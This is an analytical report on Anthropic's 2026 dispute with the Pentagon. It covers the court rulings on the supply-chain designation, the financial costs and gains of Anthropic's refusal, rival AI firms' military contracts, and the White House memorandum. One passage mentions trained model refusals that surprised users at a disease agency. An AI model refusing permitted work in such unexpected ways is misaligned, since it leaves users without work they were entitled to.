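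But the conflict remains, because Lin held that the section 3252 designation was also retaliation, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day, with Michael's memorandum supporting each. The memorandum gives several reasons for distrusting Anthropic, starting with the refusal and later citing the hostile press as something that made the risk worse. One fair reading is that the refusal started the process and anger at the publicity helped turn it into a designation. If so, the outcome depends on how much of the decision a court attributes to that anger, and how willing it is to question whether an official's stated national security reasons are the real ones.

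The two courts also differed about notice. Hegseth had skipped the advance hearing by claiming urgency. The department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic answered it, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority held that any error had done no harm, because Anthropic had since made its case and failed, and could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also found no violation of due process, because the need to act quickly allowed the department to hear from the company afterward.

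This reasoning is less convincing than the majority's reading of the statute. Hegseth had told the public on February 27 that his decision was final. His refusal to change his mind three months later, with two lawsuits under way, is weak evidence of what a hearing might have achieved before he committed himself. The urgency is also debatable. The government wanted Claude out of its contractors' work at once but expected Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. A military at war might reasonably need time to replace a product it distrusts, but the six-month period suggests that it could also have spared a few days to ask whether the product had a back door.

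### Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and concluded that it did not cover Anthropic. (The case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" it. That appears to be a slip that dropped a "not", since it contradicts the passages of the dissent that Bot Mutiny quoted and would have left her with little reason to dissent on the statute.)

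Her argument begins with the words around "manipulate" in the statute. The word comes at the end of a list, after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought these terms limited its meaning to acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. Ordinary language often works this way. If a football league bans players from punching, kicking or otherwise touching the referee, nobody thinks it has banned handshakes.

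On Henderson's reading of the law, motive and honesty both matter. A supplier manipulates a product by hiding a function that shuts down a radar, but not by telling the customer in advance what the product may not be used for and then holding the customer to that agreement. She concluded that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

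She was also concerned that whichever supplier replaced Anthropic would know it had to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. The law would then give the secretary a way to win contract disputes, although Congress had written it to protect computer systems. This could plausibly happen to OpenAI, whose agreement with the department also contains language on domestic surveillance. Under the majority's reading, a future secretary who regretted that language could point to OpenAI's training methods and call the company a supply chain risk.

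The best objection to the dissent is based on the same list of verbs. Congress put "maliciously" in front of one of them, which suggests that it knew how to require a bad motive when it wanted to. The list also includes "extract data", which a supplier might do for ordinary reasons. And if "manipulate" covers only deceptive acts, the change from "an adversary" to "any person" broadens the statute less, though it would still add dishonest American suppliers who are clearly not adversaries.

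Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports her result with a different argument. He criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's statements show it had different threats in mind. Judges disagree about how much such statements should count, but the statements are most useful when a word can have two meanings, as "manipulate" can.

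Henderson's distinction fits the two limits very well, because Anthropic had stated them openly in its terms. It is a little harder to apply to restrictions built into the model, because a trained refusal can surprise the user and sometimes the developer. The staff at the disease agency had presumably not expected theirs. But an unexpected refusal isn't deceptive, and Anthropic had not concealed that it trains Claude to refuse some requests. If the department's real worry was unexpected behavior, it had a good reason to test the model and perhaps to buy a different one. Henderson's point was that a law about sabotage shouldn't be used against a product merely because it may disappoint the buyer.

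### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's reading of the statute gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth justified skipping the advance hearing with a single sentence asserting urgency, and the majority was wrong to treat this as harmless.
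- Earlier decisions of the same court require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to withhold it. Anthropic said it had received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations".
- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own words, while Lin found direct evidence of it in a parallel designation.

The third argument may be the most awkward for the court, because it depends on the court's own precedents rather than on a new law that few judges have interpreted. The first argument matters more to other companies. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned in its petition that American companies would risk punishment for turning down the Pentagon. Several of Anthropic's earlier supporters filed again, including the former defense secretary Leon Panetta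 and the Catholic theologians.

Morse expected the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. The petition was still undecided when he wrote on November 20. The section 4713 designation stays in force until the court acts, and either side could then go to the Supreme Court. Lin's ruling may also face years of appeals. The government's appeal from her March order was paused to wait for the D.C. Circuit, which may not be finished with the case.

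### Anthropic's sincerity in court

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic meant what it said. Lin had to decide why the government had acted. The First Amendment protects a company's speech whether it speaks from conviction or to impress customers, so Anthropic could have won on the same evidence even if its limits had been a marketing plan. Katsas's remark about "noble intentions" doesn't establish Anthropic's sincerity either. He had just held that intentions were irrelevant, so praising them did not affect his decision.

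The designation that survived is equally poor evidence against the company. The majority found that the department could treat Anthropic's ordinary way of building models as a risk, not that the company had sabotaged anything or planned to. Neither court settled whether a private supplier should set limits on a war. Lin left the department free to buy elsewhere, and Katsas treated balancing the risks from a new technology as the secretary's job. Only Henderson came close to defending a supplier's right to set conditions, but she was interpreting a statute about supply chains.

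The cases show how Anthropic's safety methods look to a customer who distrusts it. In San Francisco, Anthropic did well partly by proving how little control it has over Claude once the department has installed it. This answered the charge of sabotage very well, but a company worried about unreliable AI might have preferred more control over a model used in war.

In Washington, Anthropic lost because the majority treated the control it does have, training its models to follow good principles, as the source of the risk. That training is close to the company's core purpose, and it is the one safeguard that still works on a network Anthropic can't see. If the majority's reading stands, a developer that wants to keep the military as a customer has a reason to put fewer principles into the models it sells there, or at least fewer that might lead a model to refuse an order.

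## What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it gained

When Amodei refused on February 26, the only loss he could be sure of was small. The department's $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year). That revenue was roughly $14 billion that month, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. If the contract was all Anthropic stood to lose, Anil Dash was right that refusing was an easy commercial decision.

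But Hegseth had also threatened to cut Anthropic off from anyone affiliated with the department, which could cover a large part of American business.

### What Anthropic could expect to lose

Anthropic quantified that threat on March 9, eleven days after the refusal. Babu and Thomas reported for Reuters that chief financial officer Krishna Rao, chief commercial officer Paul Smith, and head of public sector business Thiyagu Ramasamy described the damage in court filings.

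In a sworn statement quoted at length in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Rao described two ways customers might react. If they read the government's actions narrowly, they would stop using Claude only in their work for the department, which Rao estimated put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. If they read the actions broadly, they would fear losing their government contracts for doing any business with Anthropic. Rao expected defense contractors to be the most likely to take this broad reading, and estimated that Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from such customers. After adjusting for how likely each customer was to take the broad reading, Rao estimated that the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

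The table compares these amounts with the $14 billion in annualized revenue. Rao gave no exact figures, so the ranges only illustrate what "hundreds of millions" and "multiple billions" could mean.

| Possible loss | Amount in a year | Share of annualized revenue, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The department's agreement, fully spent | $100 million | 0.7 percent |
| Customers take the narrow reading | $200 million to $900 million | 1.4 to 6.4 percent |
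| Many customers take the broad reading | $2 billion to $5 billion | 14 to 36 percent |

The percentages probably overstate the danger, because Anthropic was growing so fast that it could expect to earn far more than $14 billion in 2026. Still, losing billions of dollars would have been serious for a company that, by Rao's account, had earned only a little over $5 billion since it began selling its products.

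Anthropic was also losing money. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first, the quarter of the refusal. It depended on investors to cover such losses and pay for new models. Rao feared a spiral in which losing customers would drive away investors, and trouble raising money would drive away more customers. If that went on long enough, Rao warned, Anthropic could not train its next generation of models.

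The worst possible outcome was more damaging than any in the table. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan reported, and all three companies sell to the US military. Amazon and Google also provide much of the computing power that Claude runs on. If they had taken Hegseth's announcement literally and ended all business with Anthropic, the company might not have survived in anything like its existing form. This was never likely, because they had strong commercial and legal reasons not to do so. But Rao's estimate averages over what customers might do, so it gives little idea of how severe the damage would have been.

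These statements warrant caution for two reasons. Anthropic was asking a court for urgent help and needed to show serious harm, so its executives had a strong incentive to emphasize the larger numbers. Amodei had also written four days earlier that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected. The two accounts are compatible, since Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered and Rao was describing what frightened customers might do, but each account also suited its audience.

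The other reason is that Rao wrote after Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, so the estimates do not show what Anthropic's leaders thought on February 26, when they may have hoped that Hegseth was bluffing or that a deal was close. But the leaders had heard the threat to cut off the department's affiliates, and they could have worked out the rough scale of the danger from their own customer list.

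### What it did lose

Some of the harm was immediate. One investor told Rao that the department had contacted several companies the investor backed over the weekend after the two bans to ask about their use of Claude. Law firms advised clients who worked for the department to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Smith told the court that one customer had paused a $15 million deal, and that deals worth $80 million were held up because customers demanded the right to cancel.

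Together those deals were worth $95 million, a little less than the department's agreement would pay in a year at its ceiling. They were delayed rather than lost, and Smith's account covered less than two weeks of the crisis. The delays confirm that the dispute worried customers who had no part in it, but they are far from enough to establish a loss in the billions.

1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, also abandoned an investment in Anthropic. A firm that close to the president may have had political objections to the company anyway, so its decision is weak evidence about investors in general.

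The spiral that Rao feared did not happen, and other investors were eager to fund Anthropic. When Rao wrote in March, the company had raised more than $60 billion in total. In late May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Particle News. By October the total had reached $141 billion, of which $131 billion was still on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

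The damage was modest partly because Judge Lin blocked the two wider bans within a month. Only the narrower section 4713 designation stayed in force, so Anthropic's situation was much closer to Rao's narrow reading than to the broad one. This outcome doesn't show that the threat was empty, because Anthropic could not have known in February which judge would hear its case or how quickly the judge would act.

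The total revenue Anthropic lost because of the dispute is unclear. Its sales were doubling, so the loss of a customer who quietly chose another supplier would hardly show up in its accounts. Anthropic did lose the department's own business, and presumably some work for the department's contractors.

### What it gained, and what it would have gained anyway

The most visible gain came on February 28, the day after the bans, when Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. Many people evidently wanted to support the company, or were at least curious about the dispute. Some may have been reacting against OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

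The later figures are far larger:

- Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times the figure for the first half of 2025.
- It was $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.
- Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported.
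- The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
- The shares closed their first day at just over $97, Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

The timing gives only weak support for crediting the refusal with some of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an average growth rate of more than 80 percent a quarter, and most of that first quarter was over before the refusal. Growth then rose to about 144 percent in the second quarter, the first full one after the refusal, and fell to about 47 percent in the third.

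Anthropic's sales seem to have followed the quality and price of its models rather than public reaction to the refusal. Second-quarter growth could be cited as evidence that the refusal helped business, but growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when the public knew just as much about it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to users' dislike of several new Anthropic models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts had also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

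The share price is no better as evidence. Investors paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated the day before pricing. They knew about the designation, so they evidently thought the company could withstand it, but that doesn't mean they thought it had made the company more valuable.

### What Anthropic told investors

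A company selling shares to the public must describe its risks in a prospectus and can be sued for leaving out something important. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a draft that Reuters saw earlier that month. In it, Anthropic listed the February order and the designation among its dealings with the government and said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of them.

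Lawyers use "may" in risk warnings whether or not the harm has begun, so even eight months after the event, readers can infer little from the word about what Anthropic had already lost. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn investors about policy changes, particularly companies that sell to governments.

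Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported a more specific warning from Anthropic that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts. According to Smith, customers had done two of these things in March. Anthropic also thought the fight could seriously damage its reputation however the court cases ended. This suggests that the company did not regard the refusal as a publicity triumph, although its lawyers would probably have insisted on the warning anyway.

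Anthropic expected the political trouble to continue. It told investors that "influential political figures" had criticized its public positions and values, but did not name Trump, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It thought officials might investigate it, enforce rules against it that they did not enforce against similar rivals, or treat it worse in contracts and staff visa decisions. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' conclusion that Anthropic nevertheless had no plans to change its behavior. The company said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

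Besides the two limits, these warnings cover Anthropic's support for AI regulation, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust questions about its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic would have had political enemies even if Hegseth had never sent an ultimatum, so only part of this risk comes from the refusal.

### The June export controls

In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, dated the order to June 12. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, so the order affected far more customers than the designation had. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

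If the Pentagon dispute led to the restrictions, the refusal harmed Anthropic much more than it first appeared. The best evidence for a link is Hegseth's reaction. That Sunday he posted that his department had expelled Anthropic "forever" three months earlier and that every passing day proved it right. Fortune (2026) called this a victory lap and took it as a sign that the government's hostility would continue. But a rival department imposed the restrictions, and Hegseth's satisfaction with them doesn't show that the Pentagon dispute caused them.

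Other evidence suggests that the export controls were not revenge. Only a week earlier, Sunil (2026) had reported in *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security 'risk'* that Anthropic's relations with the White House were improving. According to Lawfare, OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful new models in general. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions within three weeks, while Hegseth has kept his designation. Still, officials gave Anthropic an order when they had only made a request of OpenAI, so the dispute may have made them quicker to compel Anthropic. That is a guess, and the export controls should not count as a cost of the refusal without better evidence.

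The financial damage was limited in any case. Nearly all of the interruption fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled.

### Whether refusing was good marketing

Jack Poulson suspects that the feud was a marketing strategy. Testing that suspicion requires asking whether a company that cared only about money would have made the same choice, knowing what Anthropic knew on February 26.

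On these figures, Anthropic would have needed to expect a very large reward from refusing. If its leaders saw only a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 billion, the expected loss was $300 million, more than the ceiling of the whole agreement. New users of a free app would not easily make up for that. A $20-a-month subscriber brings in $240 a year, so covering $300 million would take 1.25 million new subscribers who stayed for a full year. Covering the full $3 billion would have taken 12.5 million.

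The refusal also appealed most to people other than the business customers responsible for Anthropic's lead. In response, the business customers Smith described paused deals or asked for a way out. A bank choosing software for the next five years may admire a supplier's principles but still prefer one that the government isn't trying to ruin.

A better commercial explanation is that Anthropic was protecting its workforce. Many employees joined because of its safety mission, and the company warned in the prospectus that they might lose motivation or leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the quarter ending in September and had 5,300 employees at the end of it, which works out to about $3.2 million per employee. At that rate, losing a few hundred people could easily do more damage than losing the Pentagon as a customer, especially if they were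 the researchers who build the models and rivals were ready to hire them.

This is a serious alternative to the view that Anthropic refused on principle, because giving in might have hurt the company too. Nobody outside the company knows how many people would have resigned. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because Anthropic's staff can punish it for abandoning its values only because it spent years hiring people who believed in them. That hiring suggests sincerity, since a cynical company would probably have avoided it.

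Anthropic did little to advertise to investors that it was willing to lose money. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely and often criticizes it, concluded that it was playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If its leaders thought refusals raised its value, they chose not to emphasize that to investors.

A lesser-known figure from the prospectus may be a better test of the brand. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, according to Nolan. On first-half revenue alone, that is at least $800 million, about eight times what the department's agreement could have brought in over a year. Anthropic makes decisions about these customers out of public view, and it can monitor their use, which it can't do with the Pentagon. If it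 cut them off quickly once it caught them, it has been giving up more money for its rules than the contract was worth, but if it was slow, its conduct falls short of its brand. The estimate doesn't show how quickly it acted.

It's still possible that the refusal gained Anthropic at least as much as it lost. Trust may have helped the company keep researchers and win over cautious customers, which its accounts wouldn't show. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for ordinary investors, some of whom had perhaps first heard of the company in February. But a gain in November can't explain a decision in February unless Anthropic expected it, and its leaders had at least as much reason to expect a disaster. They took a real commercial risk, but a rich, fast-growing company could survive it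 in most cases, which makes the refusal less heroic than some of the praise suggested.

Anthropic now has far more cash to absorb the loss from a future refusal. Its public shareholders also could not easily force it to give in, because a company owned by its seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the board. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is roughly 13 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter. It can keep that commitment only by growing enormously, so a customer whose departure would slow that growth could put much more pressure on it than the Pentagon did with $200 million.

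## Whether the refusal changed how the military uses AI

The refusal hurt Anthropic, but it protected Americans only if the military ended up using AI differently. Keeping Claude out of mass surveillance protects nobody if another company's model is used for it instead.

The department was arranging replacements before Amodei refused. By February 23 xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok model on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). One source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close" to a deal that day, but it reached one on February 27, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Google followed in late April.

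### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI announced red lines against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and added a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. It claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

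The published text's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause adds little to what the department already prohibited. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that Sam Altman's public wording also stayed close to existing Pentagon policy.

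OpenAI changed its surveillance terms within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only by reference to existing law. Legal experts soon pointed out that existing law lets agencies buy such information, Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported. On March 2 OpenAI announced new language against intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through purchased data. Altman said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

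The new clause is broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it omits the word "mass" and so could protect a single person. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Those agencies are the most likely to want this kind of analysis.

The clause also has two weaknesses. It covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who targets a foreigner and collects Americans' messages in the process may not have broken it. It also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asked OpenAI to explain what it counts as mass domestic surveillance and whether it thinks any such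 surveillance is currently legal.

The table compares Anthropic's terms with what is publicly known of OpenAI's and Google's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, as amended March 2 | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses allowed by its defense terms, minus the two limits | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
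| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including analysis of bulk purchased data | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical control after delivery | None | Cloud only; OpenAI runs its own safety filters | Google must help adjust its filters on request |
| Company staff involved | No role in monitoring use | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances | Not disclosed |

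### Whether OpenAI can refuse a lawful use

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). On her reading, the text OpenAI first published gives the company no "free-standing right to prohibit otherwise-lawful government use". Anthropic had wanted that right for its two limits.

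Tillipman thinks the OpenAI language has some value, because repeating the law in a contract can give the company a remedy it would otherwise lack. OpenAI could not normally sue over other people's privacy rights, but it could complain that the government had broken the contract, and it says it could then terminate. To terminate, it would have to find out about the breach and be willing to risk the treatment Anthropic received.

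OpenAI also maintains that the contract freezes today's rules, so the department could not loosen its weapons policy and then use the models more freely. Tillipman found limited support for this in the published text, which cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023. Astral Codex Ten was more skeptical, arguing that contracts don't usually work this way and that the department can change many of the rules itself. The wording supports the skeptics on the most important point, human control. The sentence about human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date, while the dated reference is in a sentence about testing.

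OpenAI's stronger protection may be technical. It runs the models on its own cloud system, keeps them off drones and other devices in the field, and says it has "full discretion" over the filters that monitor their use. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude on the department's networks. OpenAI criticized other AI companies for loosening their models' guardrails and relying on usage policies, which fairly describes what Anthropic had done with Claude Gov.

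If those filters work as OpenAI describes, the department avoided two contractual limits but got a supplier that can block its requests. Tillipman (2026) points out that this control could constrain the military more than the clauses Anthropic wanted. But the published text doesn't settle whether "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's discretion prevails when a filter blocks a lawful request.

Keeping models in the cloud is also a weaker barrier to autonomous warfare than OpenAI suggests. A model in a distant data center could still choose targets and send orders to connected drones, unless OpenAI's filters and staff stopped it. The digital rights group EFF does not trust such arrangements to restrain surveillance either, and argues that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to control intelligence agencies.

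### What Google and xAI accepted

Google's agreement gives the company less control. It allows the government to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must also help change its safety settings when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

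The contract says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, dismissed this as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The contract's wording is also odd, because human oversight does not make mass surveillance less intrusive.

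The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 560 Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse a deal of this kind. Google signed anyway, but in February it had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. A company can evidently still decline a particular project even if it accepts broad terms for its general models.

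xAI is not publicly known to have comparable safeguards. It accepted the department's standard before Anthropic's refusal became final, so the department had one willing replacement regardless of what Amodei decided.

### How long Claude stayed

The removal order of March 5 gave the department's components 180 days, until about September 1, to comply. Some moved early, including the Marine Corps, which had decided by March 20 not to use Claude in the Maven Smart System, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

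Replacing Claude in the Iran war took longer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

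On September 10 Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources contradicted him in October, saying Claude was still in use in Maven in late September.

Both accounts could be partly true if the department had switched Maven's main tasks and left Claude running in a few places, but Michael said "all". He also had a reason to make the change sound easy, since the department had depended heavily on Anthropic and was defending its designation of the company in court. The missed deadline fits the BBC's account better. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that account, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

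The refusal therefore did not take Claude out of the war. It remained in military use for about seven months after the ban.

Michael called the transition "great". He said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Speed is an advantage in a war, but it is little evidence of how often a model suggests the wrong building. If a replacement makes more mistakes than Claude did, the refusal could have increased the risk that worried Amodei. No public comparison of the models' error rates in Maven shows whether any replacement does.

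Other parts of the government had more freedom to keep Claude, especially after Judge Lin's August ruling. Axios reported that officials were already working in April to give the wider government access to Anthropic's models. It is unclear how many civilian agencies went back to Claude.

The National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model is more puzzling, because the agency belongs to the department that had ordered Anthropic's products removed. The administration was also not united about the company. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

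### The June memorandum

On June 5, President Trump made part of the department's position general policy by signing *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He ordered national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. They can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing intelligence on threats, and these waivers might cover work like the National Security Agency's.

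Anthropic's old arrangement arguably satisfied this rule better than OpenAI's does, because Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed. OpenAI runs its own filters and claims the right to update them as it sees fit. If that claim is accurate, OpenAI can prevent some uses and change the system, so either the government has approved the arrangement or the two sides will eventually have to renegotiate it.

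The rule is also less clear about the two limits than one might expect. A contract clause against mass surveillance gives a supplier grounds to object but no ability to switch the model off. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by two Council on Foreign Relations experts, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, concluded that the memorandum settles who controls a system once it is in use, but not whether the supplier, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the government may do with it.

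Trump prohibited only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which leaves the rules for analyzing lawfully purchased records unchanged. He also gave the department 90 days to update its weapons directive. Michael Horowitz, who once helped oversee that policy at the Pentagon, thought an update was sensible and already expected, but said its value would depend on its contents.

Observers disagreed about whether the memorandum added or removed restraints overall. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* described new restraints, including protection against relying too much on contractors with their own agendas. The privacy group EPIC thought the memorandum only paid lip service to civil liberties, as it wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). They were partly assessing different things, since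 limiting the military's dependence on its suppliers may do nothing to protect the public from the military.

### What Congress did

Congress made more progress on weapons than on surveillance. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would write much of the department's weapons policy into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that:

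- human operators be able to supervise autonomous systems and to intervene or shut them down;
- systems keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets;
- the department track failures and near misses;
- AI never make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft is less strict than Anthropic's limit, since the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them. But it would apply to every supplier, and it addresses problems that Anthropic's limit did not. Investigators could use a record of how a system chose its targets to find out whether AI played a part in a strike like the one on the school in Minab. However, the Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test these systems.

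The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills from Democratic senators. That is a serious omission, because surveillance is where existing law permits the most and where Anthropic and the department last disagreed.

None of this was law by the fall. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong rules in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

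The dispute probably helped draw Congress's attention to military AI. A campaigner at the Future of Life Institute told Axios in April that congressional offices had been getting in touch more often in recent weeks. But the Iran war was raising the same questions, and members of both parties had already proposed the ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023.

### What would have happened otherwise

The simplest argument that the refusal changed nothing is that OpenAI and xAI took over Claude's work. The two limits had not stopped anything the military was known to be doing. If Amodei had given in, the military would probably have acted in much the same way, but with one more supplier.

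This supports the Anthropic researcher's 2024 argument that nobody could realistically keep AI from the US government. If Claude was this easy to replace, Anthropic's sales did less to hasten a military AI race than critics feared, and less to defend democracies than Amodei hoped. The change took seven months and missed its deadline, so "easy" may be too strong, but the department managed it during a war.

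There is a good argument that the refusal made things worse. Suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses the government's terms. Tillipman expects the designation to encourage them to accept whatever the government demands, including terms that serve the government badly. Michael has also concluded that relying on a single model was a mistake. Having several suppliers is sensible for a military, and the department was seeking them before the break, but it leaves each supplier with little leverage if it threatens to leave.

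Google's terms fit the prediction that later contracts will have weaker safeguards if suppliers are losing leverage. The department was in a hurry to replace Claude when it accepted OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff. Two months later, with two replacements signed, it got Google to agree to help loosen filters on request. This comparison covers only two deals, and Google may have asked for less than OpenAI did.

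The best evidence that the refusal did some good is OpenAI's amendment of March 2. Scientific American reported that OpenAI added its surveillance guardrails after Altman came under intense pressure from inside and outside the company. Much of that pressure came from people comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. If Amodei had quietly accepted the department's wording the week before, few people would have argued about purchased location data, and OpenAI would have had little reason to reopen its contract.

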